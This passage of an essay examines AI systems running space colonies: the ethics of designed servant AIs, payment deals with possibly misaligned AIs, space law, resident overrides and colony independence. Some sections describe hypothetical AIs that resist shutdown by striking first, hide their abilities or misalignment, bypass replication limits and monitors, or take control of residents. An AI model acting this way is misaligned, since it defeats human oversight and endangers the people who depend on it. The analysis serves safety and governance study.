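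Another objection is that it is wrong to create a mind content to work on airlocks when the founders could have made one that wanted art and friendship. Petersen replies that a mind with those other desires would have been a different individual, so the founders have added a contented mind without depriving anyone of a better life. Petersen admits that this reply leads into population ethics, where every known answer has consequences that are hard to accept.

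Petersen's conditions would greatly restrict a colony's founders, who could not own the AI. If they no longer needed its work, they could not simply deny it the activity they had made it love, and switching it off would raise the same questions as euthanasia. An AI that reasoned its way out of wanting to serve would be free to stop.

### Self-respect, character and autonomy

In a novel by Douglas Adams, a talking cow that wants to be eaten recommends parts of its body to diners in a restaurant. Schwitzgebel and Garza think its makers did something terrible, however cheerful the cow is. They argue that a being with human-like capacities is worth as much as a human and ought to recognise this. The cow values its life less than a stranger's dinner because its makers built it that way.

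Schwitzgebel extends the argument to AI alignment in general. A reliably safe and aligned AI would never reject its designers' values or rebel, even under oppression. Any being with human-like moral standing should be able to do both, so nobody should make an AI with that standing safe and aligned in this strong sense.

The best reply is that an AI can serve without thinking little of itself. Schwitzgebel describes a man who has cleaned up a university cafeteria since the 1980s, enjoys it, and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. An AI could presumably love its job in the same way. Schwitzgebel agrees, but points out that such an AI would put its own interests first when reasonable, and would quit if conditions became bad enough. Founders would therefore have to rely on its goodwill. Schwitzgebel allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as saving humanity, but few colonies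 would qualify.

In Schwitzgebel's brief summary, Bartek Chomanski objects that designers who give an AI an overwhelming desire to serve show the vice of manipulativeness, even if the AI ends up happy and free. They are too ready to arrange its choices, leaving it only one realistic way to live and ignoring its ability to reason about the alternatives.

A defender of the designers can answer that some manipulation is justified when it prevents serious harm. A seedship's makers have to give the AI some desires, and if they left the choice to chance, they might put children in the care of an AI that enjoyed cruelty. This argument would justify giving the AI a strong aversion to hurting children, but a lifelong passion for mining would be much harder to justify this way.

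Bales thinks the problem is the AI's loss of autonomy. The AI in Bales's example is happy, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral, but it has no desires unrelated to serving. Bales assumes that people's autonomy depends partly on their relations with others and partly on how they acquired their desires. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises a relaxed scholar into becoming the psychological twin of an industrious one. Only the industrious scholar is autonomous, even though the two now think alike. If that is right, Petersen's duplicate could be less autonomous than the evolved person it matches.

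The AI servant raises two moral concerns. It wants to vacuum only because a person wants a clean room, so its desires depend entirely on someone else's. Its makers also gave it those desires so that they could use it. Bales concludes there are strong moral reasons against creating such a servant, though other reasons might outweigh them.

Petersen's point about non-existence applies here too, since this AI would never have existed without the desire to serve. Bales answers that an act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table may do her no harm, but he still shouldn't do it. Philosophers disagree about both of Bales's assumptions about autonomy, which is a more serious difficulty for his argument. Bales also concedes that autonomy might matter only because of something peculiar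 to human psychology or culture.

The argument is against making an AI that is nothing but a servant, which leaves founders other options. Bales suspects that an AI can be autonomous if its makers choose its goals with its own flourishing in mind and leave it substantial freedom in how it pursues them.

### A mind alone for centuries

The nearest case to a colony's AI in this debate is Schwitzgebel and Garza's "Sun Probe", a conscious spacecraft built to dive into the Sun. It spends three days making discoveries and then dies in ecstasy. They find its creation harder to condemn than that of Douglas Adams's cow that wants to be eaten, because the science is valuable and Sun Probe doesn't place itself below any particular person. But it bothers them that Sun Probe never had a real chance to choose something else, unlike "Second Probe", which grows up among other robots, encounters different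 values and decides to become a solar scientist before making the same dive. They therefore propose that any AI able to reflect on its values as people do should have time to explore and perhaps change them.

Sun Probe could regret its mission for three days at most. An AI at Alpha Centauri might come to hate its work 40 years into a 500-year project, when children depend on it for air and nobody can take its place. If the founders wanted it to be free to stop, they would have to send a second AI that could take over.

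Solitude itself might not be a hardship for an AI. People suffer from isolation partly because they evolved to live in groups, and on Petersen's view, a designer could make a mind that liked being alone. Hein and Baxter would switch the main AI off between the stars anyway, so it would not have to experience most of the voyage. But Second Probe met others with different values, and an AI travelling alone would have to meet them before it left. It could work in a lunar colony for some decades, where the founders could also test its aims, and then decide whether to go. If only one AI in twenty volunteered, the founders would have to raise about twenty to find one, and they would have duties to the other nineteen as well.

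Consent is more complicated for an AI that can be copied. If the colony started up a copy 300 years after launch, the copy would remember volunteering, but by then the original might have learned enough to regret it. The founders could let each copy read its predecessors' records and decide again, though a copy that refused would still be light years from anywhere else to live.

The freedom to change one's values also conflicts with precautions against value drift. Founders would reset an AI and filter out troublesome arguments to keep its values from changing. If the AI were a person, this would come close to the brainwashing that Petersen condemns. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that an AI with open values would be less useful and more dangerous, and suggest it might be wise never to build one.

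Distance weakens one of Bales's complaints, that an AI servant's desires depend on other people's. A household robot can check what its owner wants every morning, but an AI with only founding instructions has to decide for itself what a thriving colony needs. The founders would still have given the AI its desires for their own purposes.

### Making peace worth more than conflict

Founders could also treat the AI as a party with its own interests and pay it. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue for giving AGIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their aim is to protect people, so their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious.

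Under present law, they write, a company owns its AI and has strong reason to shut down or reprogram one whose goals only partly match its own. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. Each side does better by striking first, although both would be better off if neither did. The following illustrative numbers show why, with the founders' payoff first in each pair.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
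|---|---|---|
| **Founders keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Founders attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets 1 more by attacking than by keeping the peace, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that threats would help, because an AI that already expects its makers to shut it down has little more to fear. A right not to be shut down would be hard to rely on, since people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. A peace treaty would have the same weakness, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue the other for breaking it.

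Small contracts are different, because courts can enforce them and both sides gain from each one. People might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a disease. If such trades bring each side another 0.5 a year, peace is worth 8 to each over ten years, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4. Neither side then gains by attacking first, but each still needs some confidence in the other, because the best response to an attack is still to attack.

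Trade requires each side to have something the other wants. A lunar colony could trade solar panels for chips from Earth. A colony at Alpha Centauri could buy little except information, such as new designs or scientific results, and each exchange would take 8.7 years. With one trade at a time, ten years of peace would be worth 3.5, while an attack would be worth 4. At that distance, an attack might only mean taking the colony and ignoring Earth. Peace would become worth more than an attack with the third trade, after about 26 years. The two sides could make many trades at once, but each would then have to begin new trades before learning whether the other had kept its earlier promises.

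### What a colony's AI could be offered

*Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and a co-author, suggests paying potentially misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. An AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but a weaker one might have no better option. What people learned from it could help them deal with stronger AIs later. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* likewise argues for trade instead of a conflict that leaves everyone worse off.

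The best time to bargain with a colony's AI is before launch, while it is in a laboratory on Earth and has little chance of getting what it wants by force. After a century at Alpha Centauri, it might control a whole industry. Founders could offer to pay it for admitting that it didn't want to go, or that it had been hiding some of its abilities. The payment could be far smaller than the losses from finding out after it arrived.

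For the work itself, the founders could offer resources such as computing time, which the AI could use to map the oceans. They could also offer a share of the output. In the earlier numerical example, an AI that produced 141 but cost 200 to control was not worth sending. If 40 per cent of the output were enough to secure its cooperation, the founders would give up about 56 and keep about 85. This would work only if the AI wanted what it could do with its share and the founders accepted those uses.

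Release after a fixed term would suit an AI that disliked the work. It might run the colony for 50 years, train a successor, and then leave with enough machinery to set up elsewhere in the same star system. The founders would then have an independent neighbour whose plans they could not control.

All these offers assume that the AI wants something. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* calls it an open question whether AI wants anything, though some researchers think this doesn't matter as long as payment changes what the AI does. It is also unclear which version of the AI the contract would be with. If a colony's AI earned a year of ocean research and the colony then reset it to an earlier state, the version that received the reward would not remember the work. Founders might have to make the contract with all successive versions, and hope that each cared what happened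 to the next.

Payment alone would not make the arrangement fair. A forced worker can also receive a wage, and an AI that accepts a deal only to avoid deletion has not freely agreed to it. The bargain would be fairer if the founders promised to keep the AI running whether or not it accepted. A wage might be pointless for an AI that wanted only to serve, because it would spend the money on serving better.

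### Keeping a bargain across light years

The AI would first have to believe the offer. Forethought points out that people routinely lie to AI systems when they test them, and that developers control much of what an AI sees, so an AI might reasonably suspect that an offer was another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies reserve a phrase, an "honesty string", for messages they have verified as honest. Companies would announce the phrase publicly, so that AIs learned about it in training, and block other people from using it. Once a colony's AI had built its own telescopes, it could check some things, such as whether it had really left the Solar System, but it could not check whether anyone on Earth still meant to pay.

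The founders would have a similar problem with the AI's work. Suppose they promised to send a shipment of advanced machinery once a habitat was finished. News of its completion would take more than four years to reach them, and would consist mainly of the AI's own reports. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would then need 44 years to deliver the machinery. The AI would wait about 48 years for its payment, and the people who had made the promise might be dead. Their successors would already have the habitat, and could save money by not sending the ship.

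The AI's control of the colony would be an even greater obstacle. If the founders offered it a fifth of the output, it would already control all of it. It would have no reason to hand over the other four fifths unless it valued the agreement itself or wanted something only Earth could provide. *Being honest with AIs* suggests compensating AIs so that they don't regret helping people, but accepts that compensation would need a cap. No company could fully compensate an AI for giving up an 80 per cent chance of taking over the world. An AI that gave up a whole star system would be in a similar position.

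Smaller bargains would limit how much either side could lose. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* mentions many small deals, more like ordinary commerce, as an alternative to one large negotiated settlement. Founders could load the ship with encrypted designs for better reactors and chips, and transmit a key each time the AI finished a stage of the work. A key is short enough to send over even the slowest link, and the AI could not take it by force. But the AI might invent a better reactor itself before the key arrived. A second AI in the colony could avoid the delay by holding the keys and inspecting the work, but the founders would have to trust it to stay honest and to protect the keys from the first AI.

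The founders could also pay the AI on Earth. Before launch, they might set up a fund to run a copy of the AI there or support a cause it cared about, with independent trustees releasing the money in instalments. The AI would then have something to lose that it could not seize at Alpha Centauri. If it had the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, it could own the fund and sue the trustees if they failed to pay. It would learn of a missed payment more than four years late, and its complaint would take just as long to reach a court.

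## Who would answer for the colony under law and to its residents

If the AI running a colony broke a contract or let someone die, nobody could sue the AI under present law. International space law holds states responsible for activities beyond Earth, even those of private companies. Diplomats negotiated the main treaties in the 1960s and 1970s, when machines only carried out decisions made by people. According to von der Dunk (2025), law has always addressed humans and their acts, and space technology mostly helps people to act, though AI may be the exception.

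### Which state is responsible

The central agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (United Nations, 2002). Article II bars states from appropriating any part of space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A company can own a factory on the Moon, but its government can't annex the ground beneath it. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) adds that a state can't get around this with AI, for example by having machines keep others out of an area.

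A colony that copies its own machinery could occupy land without anyone claiming it. The 512 factories that NASA's 1980 design might produce in ten years would cover almost six square kilometres. If they stood on the best ice deposit near the lunar south pole, other countries would lose the use of that ice. States also disagree about whether mining counts as appropriation. By late 2024, 43 had joined the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles under which mining is not inherently appropriation.

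Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. This is unusual, because a state seldom answers for private conduct under general international law. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", but the treaty doesn't define which state that is.

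The International Institute of Space Law gives the example of a satellite that one country operates, with AI from a second country, a server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. Its working group could not agree on who should supervise the satellite. One member favoured the software developer's state, because that state may be the only one able to oversee maintenance and updates. Others favoured the state that deploys and controls the satellite. Neither answer works well for a colony at Alpha Centauri, where updates would take more than four years to arrive and nobody on Earth would control the colony day to day.

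Most scholars think the appropriate state is at least the one with jurisdiction over the object. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and its personnel. If Japan registered a habitat on Mars, Japanese law would apply inside it. JURIST's *The Lunar Jurisdictional Trap* asks whether the ground under an AI-run Russian reactor would become an extension of Russian territory. Article II rules that out legally, but the practical difference might be small for people at the site.

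The treaty is less clear about what a colony builds for itself. Article VIII protects the ownership of objects "constructed on a celestial body", but its rule on jurisdiction covers objects launched into space, and a factory that robots made from lunar soil was never launched. After twenty years of growth, such structures might make up most of a colony's mass. Article VI would still apply, since it covers activities rather than objects, but a victim seeking compensation would have a harder case to make.

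### Who can claim compensation

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if the state launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The Liability Convention of 1972 sets out the details.

| Who suffers the damage | When the launching state must pay under the Convention |
|---|---|
| People and property on the Earth's surface, and aircraft in flight | Almost always, even if nobody was at fault |
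| Another state's space object, and people or property on board | Only if the launching state, or persons it is responsible for, were at fault |
| The launching state's own nationals | Never |
| Foreigners who help to operate the object | Never, while they are taking part |

Residents would therefore get little from the Convention. If the AI misread a pressure sensor and a habitat lost its air, the families of victims who were citizens of the launching state would have no claim under the Convention. The family of a foreigner who worked in the greenhouse would probably have no claim either. These families could still sue in a country's courts if its law allowed it.

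A state stays liable for what it launches even if someone else later buys it. It could therefore owe compensation for damage caused by a colony it sold a century earlier, although it can leave either treaty on a year's notice.

The Convention's deadlines would also be hard to meet far from Earth. A state normally has a year to make a claim after it learns of the damage. If negotiations haven't settled the claim after another year, either side can call for a three-member commission, which is supposed to decide within a year. A commission that needed a record from Alpha Centauri would wait 8.7 years for it. Its decision would bind the two states only if they had agreed to that.

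### What "continuing supervision" can require

On the most permissive reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, each state can decide how much supervision is enough. Ground Based Space Matters' *By the Outer Space Treaty's Own Terms* (2016) argues that each country may choose what form authorisation takes, how often supervision must happen and which activities need authorising at all. Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, argues that American regulators can't block private missions on the basis of Article VI. In practice, the scope of supervision depends on national space laws, as Aoki, Jah and Hobe point out in *Authorization of Space Activities*. A government could therefore decide that one report a year from a Mars colony is enough supervision.

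Other lawyers think that Article VI requires people to take part in the AI's decisions. Long (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty*, finds that the treaty strongly implies that people must oversee or approve at least some decisions of a privately owned "intelligent space object". Martin and Freeland write that states must supervise private activities even when AI agents are involved, and that people will have to intervene after the initial programming. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA, 2025) describes supervision as lasting throughout a mission's life.

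Jesús Bernal Allende, a consultant who promotes his own legal framework, wants most supervision to happen before launch. In an interview with Durrett in *Beyond ‘Do No Harm’*, he proposes that authorities certify in advance what an AI may do alone and audit its decisions afterwards. He calls the "human in the loop" a legal fiction once the delay exceeds 24 minutes. But no single delay can mark the limit, because a decision about a mining plan can wait far longer than one about a burst air line. Bernal makes a similar point about speed on a Kratos podcast, citing thousands of satellites that make decisions faster than anyone could review them.

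On the Moon, a state could meet the strict standard by keeping controllers on duty, but at Alpha Centauri it could veto only projects that can wait nine years for its answer. If Article VI requires human approval of any decision that can't wait that long, no state could lawfully authorise a private colony there. The strict reading would also rule out some other deep-space missions, which Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, in *Space Liability*, expect to be possible only without human control.

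A government could avoid the supervision clause by running the colony itself, because the clause covers only private activities, but it would then be directly responsible for everything the AI did. The permissive reading of the clause protects a state less than it may seem to, because Article VI also requires states to ensure that national activities comply with the treaty. A state that asked for one report every ten years would still be responsible for what happened in between.

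Supervision is probably best read as requiring the power to change what happens. For a private colony at Alpha Centauri, a licence could list the acts the AI may perform alone and those, such as launching another starship, that must wait for approval. Before the colony mission launched, the state would have to test whether the AI would wait, since the state could do little about a breach afterwards.

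Article IX adds a duty to consult other states before an activity that might cause them harmful interference. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, argues that automated satellites already act too quickly for this. SpaceX's satellites made tens of thousands of collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2024. Ormsbee suggests having the machines consult each other instantly. That would suit two neighbouring colonies on Mars, whose AIs could agree in seconds on where to dig, before their governments heard about it. But each government would have to decide beforehand what its AI could agree to.

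### Finding fault when an AI made the decision

Suppose two countries have bases near each other on Mars. During a dust storm, one base's AI sends out a digger, which crashes into the other base's greenhouse. The greenhouse's owners can claim compensation only if they prove fault.

If the operator had tested the digger only in clear air, the case would be fairly simple, because a person would have chosen to use it in conditions it was not ready for. Some members of the International Institute of Space Law's working group would treat most AI failures the same way, as ordinary software faults, and look for a mistake in the programming, testing or deployment.

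Fault would be much harder to prove if the operator had tested everything properly and the AI had then learned for twenty years before doing something nobody predicted. The Convention refers to the fault of a state or of "persons for whom it is responsible". Long argues that an AI is not a person in law, so its decision can't be a person's fault. He also doubts that merely installing an AI should make a state liable, since that would discourage anyone from using one. The law firm Taylor Wessing warns that an operator could call the AI's behaviour unforeseeable and claim to have taken all due care. The greenhouse's owners might then receive no compensation.

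Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, proposes filling this gap with agreed standards of care that get stricter as human control decreases. The greenhouse's owners could then ask whether the digger's AI had met the standard for a machine working alone in a storm, without having to show what anyone was thinking. Li would also extend liability to companies and to states that control the AI but had no part in the launch.

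Ormsbee suggests a "reasonable person" standard, while Bernal rejects comparison with a human. He would ask whether the decision was among the best the AI could have made, given its design, information, constraints and objectives. An AI with a badly chosen objective could pass that test. If the digger's makers had set it to dig as much ore as possible, driving through the storm might have been its best decision. Bernal would address this by holding each party responsible for what it controlled and knew, so the makers would answer for the objective. Investigators would also need trustworthy records, and on Mars the AI itself might keep them.

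Long thinks victims would do better to argue under Article VI that the state failed to supervise. That claim could also bring remedies the Convention doesn't offer, such as compensation for purely economic losses or a guarantee that the harm won't happen again. Long considers Article VIII less useful because a state could avoid its duty of control by not registering the AI's spacecraft, but states that have joined the Registration Convention must register what they launch.

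Li would also relax the rule that a launching state pays for damage on Earth without proof of fault. If the state had properly certified the AI, victims would have to prove fault. He argues that states have less control over an AI's decisions than they had over early rockets, and that victims can now find out more about accidents. Li would keep the present rule until widely accepted certification standards exist.

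The case for changing the rule that victims need not prove fault seems weak. If a cargo capsule from a lunar colony fell on a town, the residents would have had no say in whether to trust the AI that sent it. The harder an AI's decisions are to explain, the harder it is for victims to prove fault, and that difficulty was one of the original reasons for the rule.

### Whether newer rules cover a colony's AI

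The Artemis Accords, which are political commitments rather than a treaty, cover matters such as registration, emergency help, mining and safety zones, but contain no rules on AI. The International Institute of Space Law has proposed a UN resolution and a working group on AI in space. *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), examines AI and space security, which is a different problem from running a settlement.

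AI laws on Earth could affect a colony's AI before launch. The European Union's AI Act covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, but none of its rules deal specifically with AI beyond Earth.

Under NASA's voluntary framework, AI should be robust, explainable, secure, accountable, fair and beneficial to people. In *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, Richards, Cernev and colleagues want to turn the framework into an international standard that also covers military uses. They warn that if an AI that monitors radiation lost contact with the system that positions a station's shields, everyone on board could suffer. A standard could require engineers to test that connection before launch, but someone on the station would still have to notice if it failed.

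### What residents would need to supervise the AI

Residents can respond to a failure without any signal delay, and they have more at stake than anyone on Earth. Space Settlement Progress' *AI networks for space settlements* describes how they might farm with AI, based on a plan by Bryce Meyer, an engineer and biologist whose company designs bioreactors. Meyer expects that settlements will often have fewer than 100 people and lack many kinds of specialist. In his plan, when sensors detect wilting crops, one AI diagnoses the problem, another proposes a remedy, such as a change in nutrients, and a third predicts the result. The settlers check the proposal and carry it out, following instructions on augmented-reality displays.

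In that plan, the residents would see the problem largely through the AI's diagnosis. Suppose the AI diagnoses a lack of nutrients, but the cause is salt building up around the roots. Adding nutrients would bring in more salt. A resident who looked only at the display would find the instruction sensible and follow it. To catch the mistake, someone would need a handheld meter that wasn't connected to the AI, and enough knowledge of plants to think of using it.

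The residents could also run one bed of crops by hand. If all the beds wilted, they would suspect the shared air or water. If only the AI's beds wilted, they would suspect the AI's settings. Tending the manual bed would also keep them in practice.

Practice matters because people are bad at watching automation that almost never fails. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers did several tasks in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when it was consistently reliable, but about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. They had no such difficulty when watching the engines was their only task. A settlement might therefore do better to give a few people undisturbed time to check the air supply than to ask everyone to keep an eye on it. It could also stage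 occasional false readings so that the people on duty get used to finding them.

Taking over in an emergency is harder still. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. Settlers who had not run an air plant by hand for ten years would probably do worse than those trained pilots.

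A larger habitat would give the settlers more time to act if the air systems failed. Meyer estimates that a farm providing ten people with a very varied diet would take up about 2,400 cubic metres. Ten people breathe out about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. If the plants died and the machines that clean the air stopped, the gas would take about nine days to reach 2 per cent of the farm's air, a level that can cause headaches. In a shelter of 100 cubic metres, it would take about nine hours. Chemical absorbers that work without power would extend both times. A few months' supply of dried food would let the settlers replant after a failed harvest.

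Residents would also need a way to overrule the AI without endangering the colony when they were wrong. Suppose the AI makes one bad decision in 1,000, and residents recognise 80 per cent of the bad decisions but also object to 5 per cent of the good ones. Over 1,000 decisions, they would make an average of about 50 mistaken objections and fewer than one correct objection. If every objection let them open valves freely, they might do more damage than the AI.

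The simplest override would put the equipment into a safe, well-tested state, such as running the fans at a fixed speed, while people investigated. If residents were wrong to override the AI, the colony would then lose some crops or power, but probably no lives. The override switch should work mechanically, because the AI could ignore a switch that only sent it a request. More drastic steps, such as replacing the AI's software, could require several residents to agree. On a seedship, these safeguards would have to wait until the first children were old enough to use them.

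Meyer doesn't expect settlers ever to trust AI completely, if only because it could be hacked. He still imagines lunar factories and retirement homes where robots do most repairs and only a few people keep things running. Those few would need to be skilled, since everyone else would depend on them.

### Who controls the air

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, has argued that space settlements favour tyranny because residents depend on machines for air. Whoever runs the air and water plants can threaten everyone with a shutdown, and residents who quarrel with their government would need a supply of air to leave, while people on Earth can usually just move away. Rulers could also use the danger of sabotage as a reason to watch people closely and restrict protest.

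In *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain* (2024), Waller expects the first permanent settlements to be authoritarian, meaning that residents don't choose their leaders in competitive elections. He gives three reasons. Missions start with a chain of command, as military expeditions do. Companies, which may pay for many settlements, are also run from the top down. And people who dislike how a group is run can normally leave or speak up, but settlers couldn't leave, and open disagreement might look like a threat to everyone's safety in a place where conditions outside are "instantaneously lethal", a description Waller quotes from Cockell.

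Waller describes three forms such rule might take. In the first, the mission's command structure extends to the whole population. In the second, which he finds most plausible, a small council of senior officers governs. In the third, job-based groups, like medieval guilds, send representatives to a common chamber. Settlers might get the third form because skilled people would be scarce and could bargain for it.

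Waller's argument is strongest for settlements of tens or hundreds of people, the size he has in mind. It does less to show that elections are impossible. A crew can follow orders during a fire and still vote each year on who gives them, and Waller thinks settlers from democracies will expect some say. He goes too far in calling electoral democracy unsuitable for space, since most of his evidence shows why founders might not set it up, not that it would fail if they did.

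Waller recommends that planners arrange in advance how leaders will be replaced, make clear who has authority, and give residents a constructive way to influence decisions. But he doubts that charters written on Earth will last long once residents begin to govern themselves. That is a good reason to build some protection into the equipment, an approach Cockell has called "freedom engineering".

Suppose 100 people live in a habitat with ten separate air plants, each able to support 15 of them. Anyone who seized three plants would still leave enough air for 105 people, so they couldn't use the air supply to threaten residents. Seizing a fourth would cause a shortage. If the habitat had one large plant instead, someone could threaten everyone's air by locking a single door. The ten plants have 50 per cent more capacity than the habitat needs, but the surplus would also help when a plant broke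 down.

Outsiders could help too, at least near Earth, though they could not visit a colony at Alpha Centauri at short notice. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to other states' representatives, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Inspectors visiting a lunar base could also talk to its residents in private.

### Whether an AI administrator would help

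An AI could remove some of the usual causes of tyranny. It would have no relatives to favour and might not care about status. It could apply the same rules to everybody and publish every decision about air, water and housing. Unlike a human governor, it could also be trained never to cut off anyone's air as a punishment, whoever gave the order.

But it would also remove some of the limits on a tyrant. Human rulers need other people to run the pumps, guard the doors and watch their opponents. If twenty technicians kept the air plants going, they could go on strike or refuse to cut off a neighbourhood's air. A ruler who could command an AI to do their work would not need them. Residents would also lose the bargaining power that Waller expects scarce skills to give them. Waller lists the high cost of policing as another obstacle to enforcing Earth's laws in a settlement, and an AI that already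 ran every camera and door would make policing cheap.

The danger therefore depends largely on who can change the AI's instructions. If the founding company could do it alone, an AI administrator would probably be worse than a council of officers, since officers can disagree. Requiring both the company and an elected residents' council to approve each change would prevent either from taking over alone. Changing the rule against using air as a punishment could require much wider agreement, so that a majority could not withhold air from a minority.

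These rules would not help if the AI itself became the tyrant, which could happen even if it did not want power. An AI like the one that sealed the airlocks in the earlier example would be controlling people's lives to protect them, and its reasons might persuade many residents. Putting one AI in charge of all ten air plants would also undo the benefit of separating them. Residents would be safer if at least seven of the plants, enough to supply everyone, could run on simple controllers that the AI could not access. They would have to maintain those controllers themselves and give up some efficiency, even though for years the AI might run the air supply better than they could.

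## The dangers of an independent colony and the decision to launch

Separate air systems and manual switches might protect residents from a colony's AI, but they would not protect people on Earth. As long as a colony needs chips or bearings from Earth, its founders can refuse to send them. Once it makes everything it needs, it can ignore its founders, arm itself or send out colonies of its own.

### What influence would remain

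Withholding imports works best on a nearby colony that cannot yet make everything it needs. Suppose a colony on Mars makes everything except chips and keeps a six-year stock of them. If its founders stop deliveries, no machine will fail for lack of a chip for six years. There would be two or three launch windows from Earth in that time, so the colony might get chips from someone else. An embargo would eventually hurt the residents as well as the AI, and the threat of one would give the colony a strong reason to learn to make chips. The founders of a colony at Alpha Centauri could withhold only information.

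A built-in limit on replication would work as well at Alpha Centauri as on the Moon. The founders could design every factory's controller not to start another factory without a code from Earth. But a colony that could make and program its own controllers could leave out this check, and the limit would then depend on the AI choosing to keep it.

Founders could also watch the colony from home. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), estimates that a telescope array 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun could make out a one-kilometre region in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. To see the same detail at Alpha Centauri, the array would need to be only about 26,000 kilometres wide, twice the diameter of the Earth. Founders might see a new shipyard this way, but more than four years after it appeared, and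 they would not see what the ships were for. A monitor on site, such as Forethought's nightwatchman, would see more and could act at once, but it would have to check any spare parts the colony made for it.

Force also becomes less useful with distance. Soldiers or machines could reach the Moon in about three days, Mars in about seven months once the planets lined up, and Alpha Centauri only after decades. Even within the Solar System, Earth might be the weaker side. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Fenwick, 2022) explains Deudney's argument that Earth's strong gravity makes it an easy target and hard to defend. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes about 22 times as much energy as lifting it out of the Moon's.

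| Means of influence | Effect of distance | Effect of closure |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld imports | Slow to work on Mars; at another star, only information is left to withhold | Fails at complete closure, or earlier if stocks outlast the dispute |
| Limit on replication | None | Fails once the colony can make and program its own controllers |
| Monitors | From Earth, they show only large works at another star, years late; on site, they still work | On-site monitors become easier to tamper with once the colony makes their parts |
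| Force | Practical on the Moon, slow on Mars, almost useless at another star | Weakens as the colony learns to repair and defend itself |

A colony beyond its founders' influence could also start new colonies. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) points out that expansion between galaxies could continue even if values drifted, as long as each settlement had its own reason to expand further. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), however, suggests that slow travel and communication between stars may isolate settlements culturally, which might limit the effort civilisations put into long programmes of expansion. It makes a possible exception for species whose members live much longer than a century, and a colony's AI might last that long.

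### Whether colonies would fight

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people should stay on Earth for at least a few centuries. Separate settlements would come to have different values, and different bodies as people adapted to life off Earth. Deudney expects this to lead to conflict, and fears that the threat from space could push Earth towards a totalitarian world government. Earth also could not stop a distant settlement from building a dangerous AI.

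Much of Deudney's case concerns asteroids, because anyone able to push one away from Earth might also push one towards it. Al Globus, who defends space settlement, replies in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that asteroids make poor weapons. Earth moves its own width along its orbit in about seven minutes, so a small timing error would make an asteroid miss. An attacker might wait hundreds of years for a suitable one, and astronomers would probably notice the change of course. Nuclear weapons are easier to aim and hide. Globus answers the concern about asteroids well, but a hostile colony could use nuclear weapons instead.

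Torres, who writes about existential risk, makes a related argument about other stars in an article for Nautilus. Natural selection, technological changes to bodies and brains, and separate cultures would turn humanity's descendants into many species that barely understood one another. They would then face what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. If one colony builds powerful lasers to deflect debris, its neighbour can't tell whether they are weapons, so it builds lasers too. That alarms the first colony, and both may end up ready for a war that neither wanted.

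On Earth, governments can keep neighbours from fighting, but Torres thinks space is too big for that. If a colony at the star Gliese 581, 20.4 light years away, came under attack, news would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 82 years to bring help. Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would work, since a victim with billions of possible enemies might never learn who had attacked it. Even a peaceful colony might strike first out of fear. Torres concludes that "every second of delayed colonization" is "immensely desirable" (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

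In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies to Torres that aggression, territorial behaviour and favouritism towards kin come from natural selection, so minds that reproduced by copying themselves would probably lose these traits. This reply is only partly convincing, because a security dilemma requires mistrust rather than aggression, and two AIs without aggression could still enter an arms race. Ćirković also treats signal delays of years or decades as comparable to those of ancient empires, which is hard to reconcile with the limit of about three months that Kohler observed.

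Ćirković is more persuasive when he argues that colonies would gain little from war. Interstellar travel would be slow and expensive, and defenders about to lose could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Even if 99 per cent of the Galaxy's stars had owners, billions would still be unclaimed. A movement that wanted to spread its beliefs could spread them far more cheaply by radio. He also dismisses some of the weapons Torres imagines. To scatter the stars of the Milky Way, an attacker would have to convert more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy.

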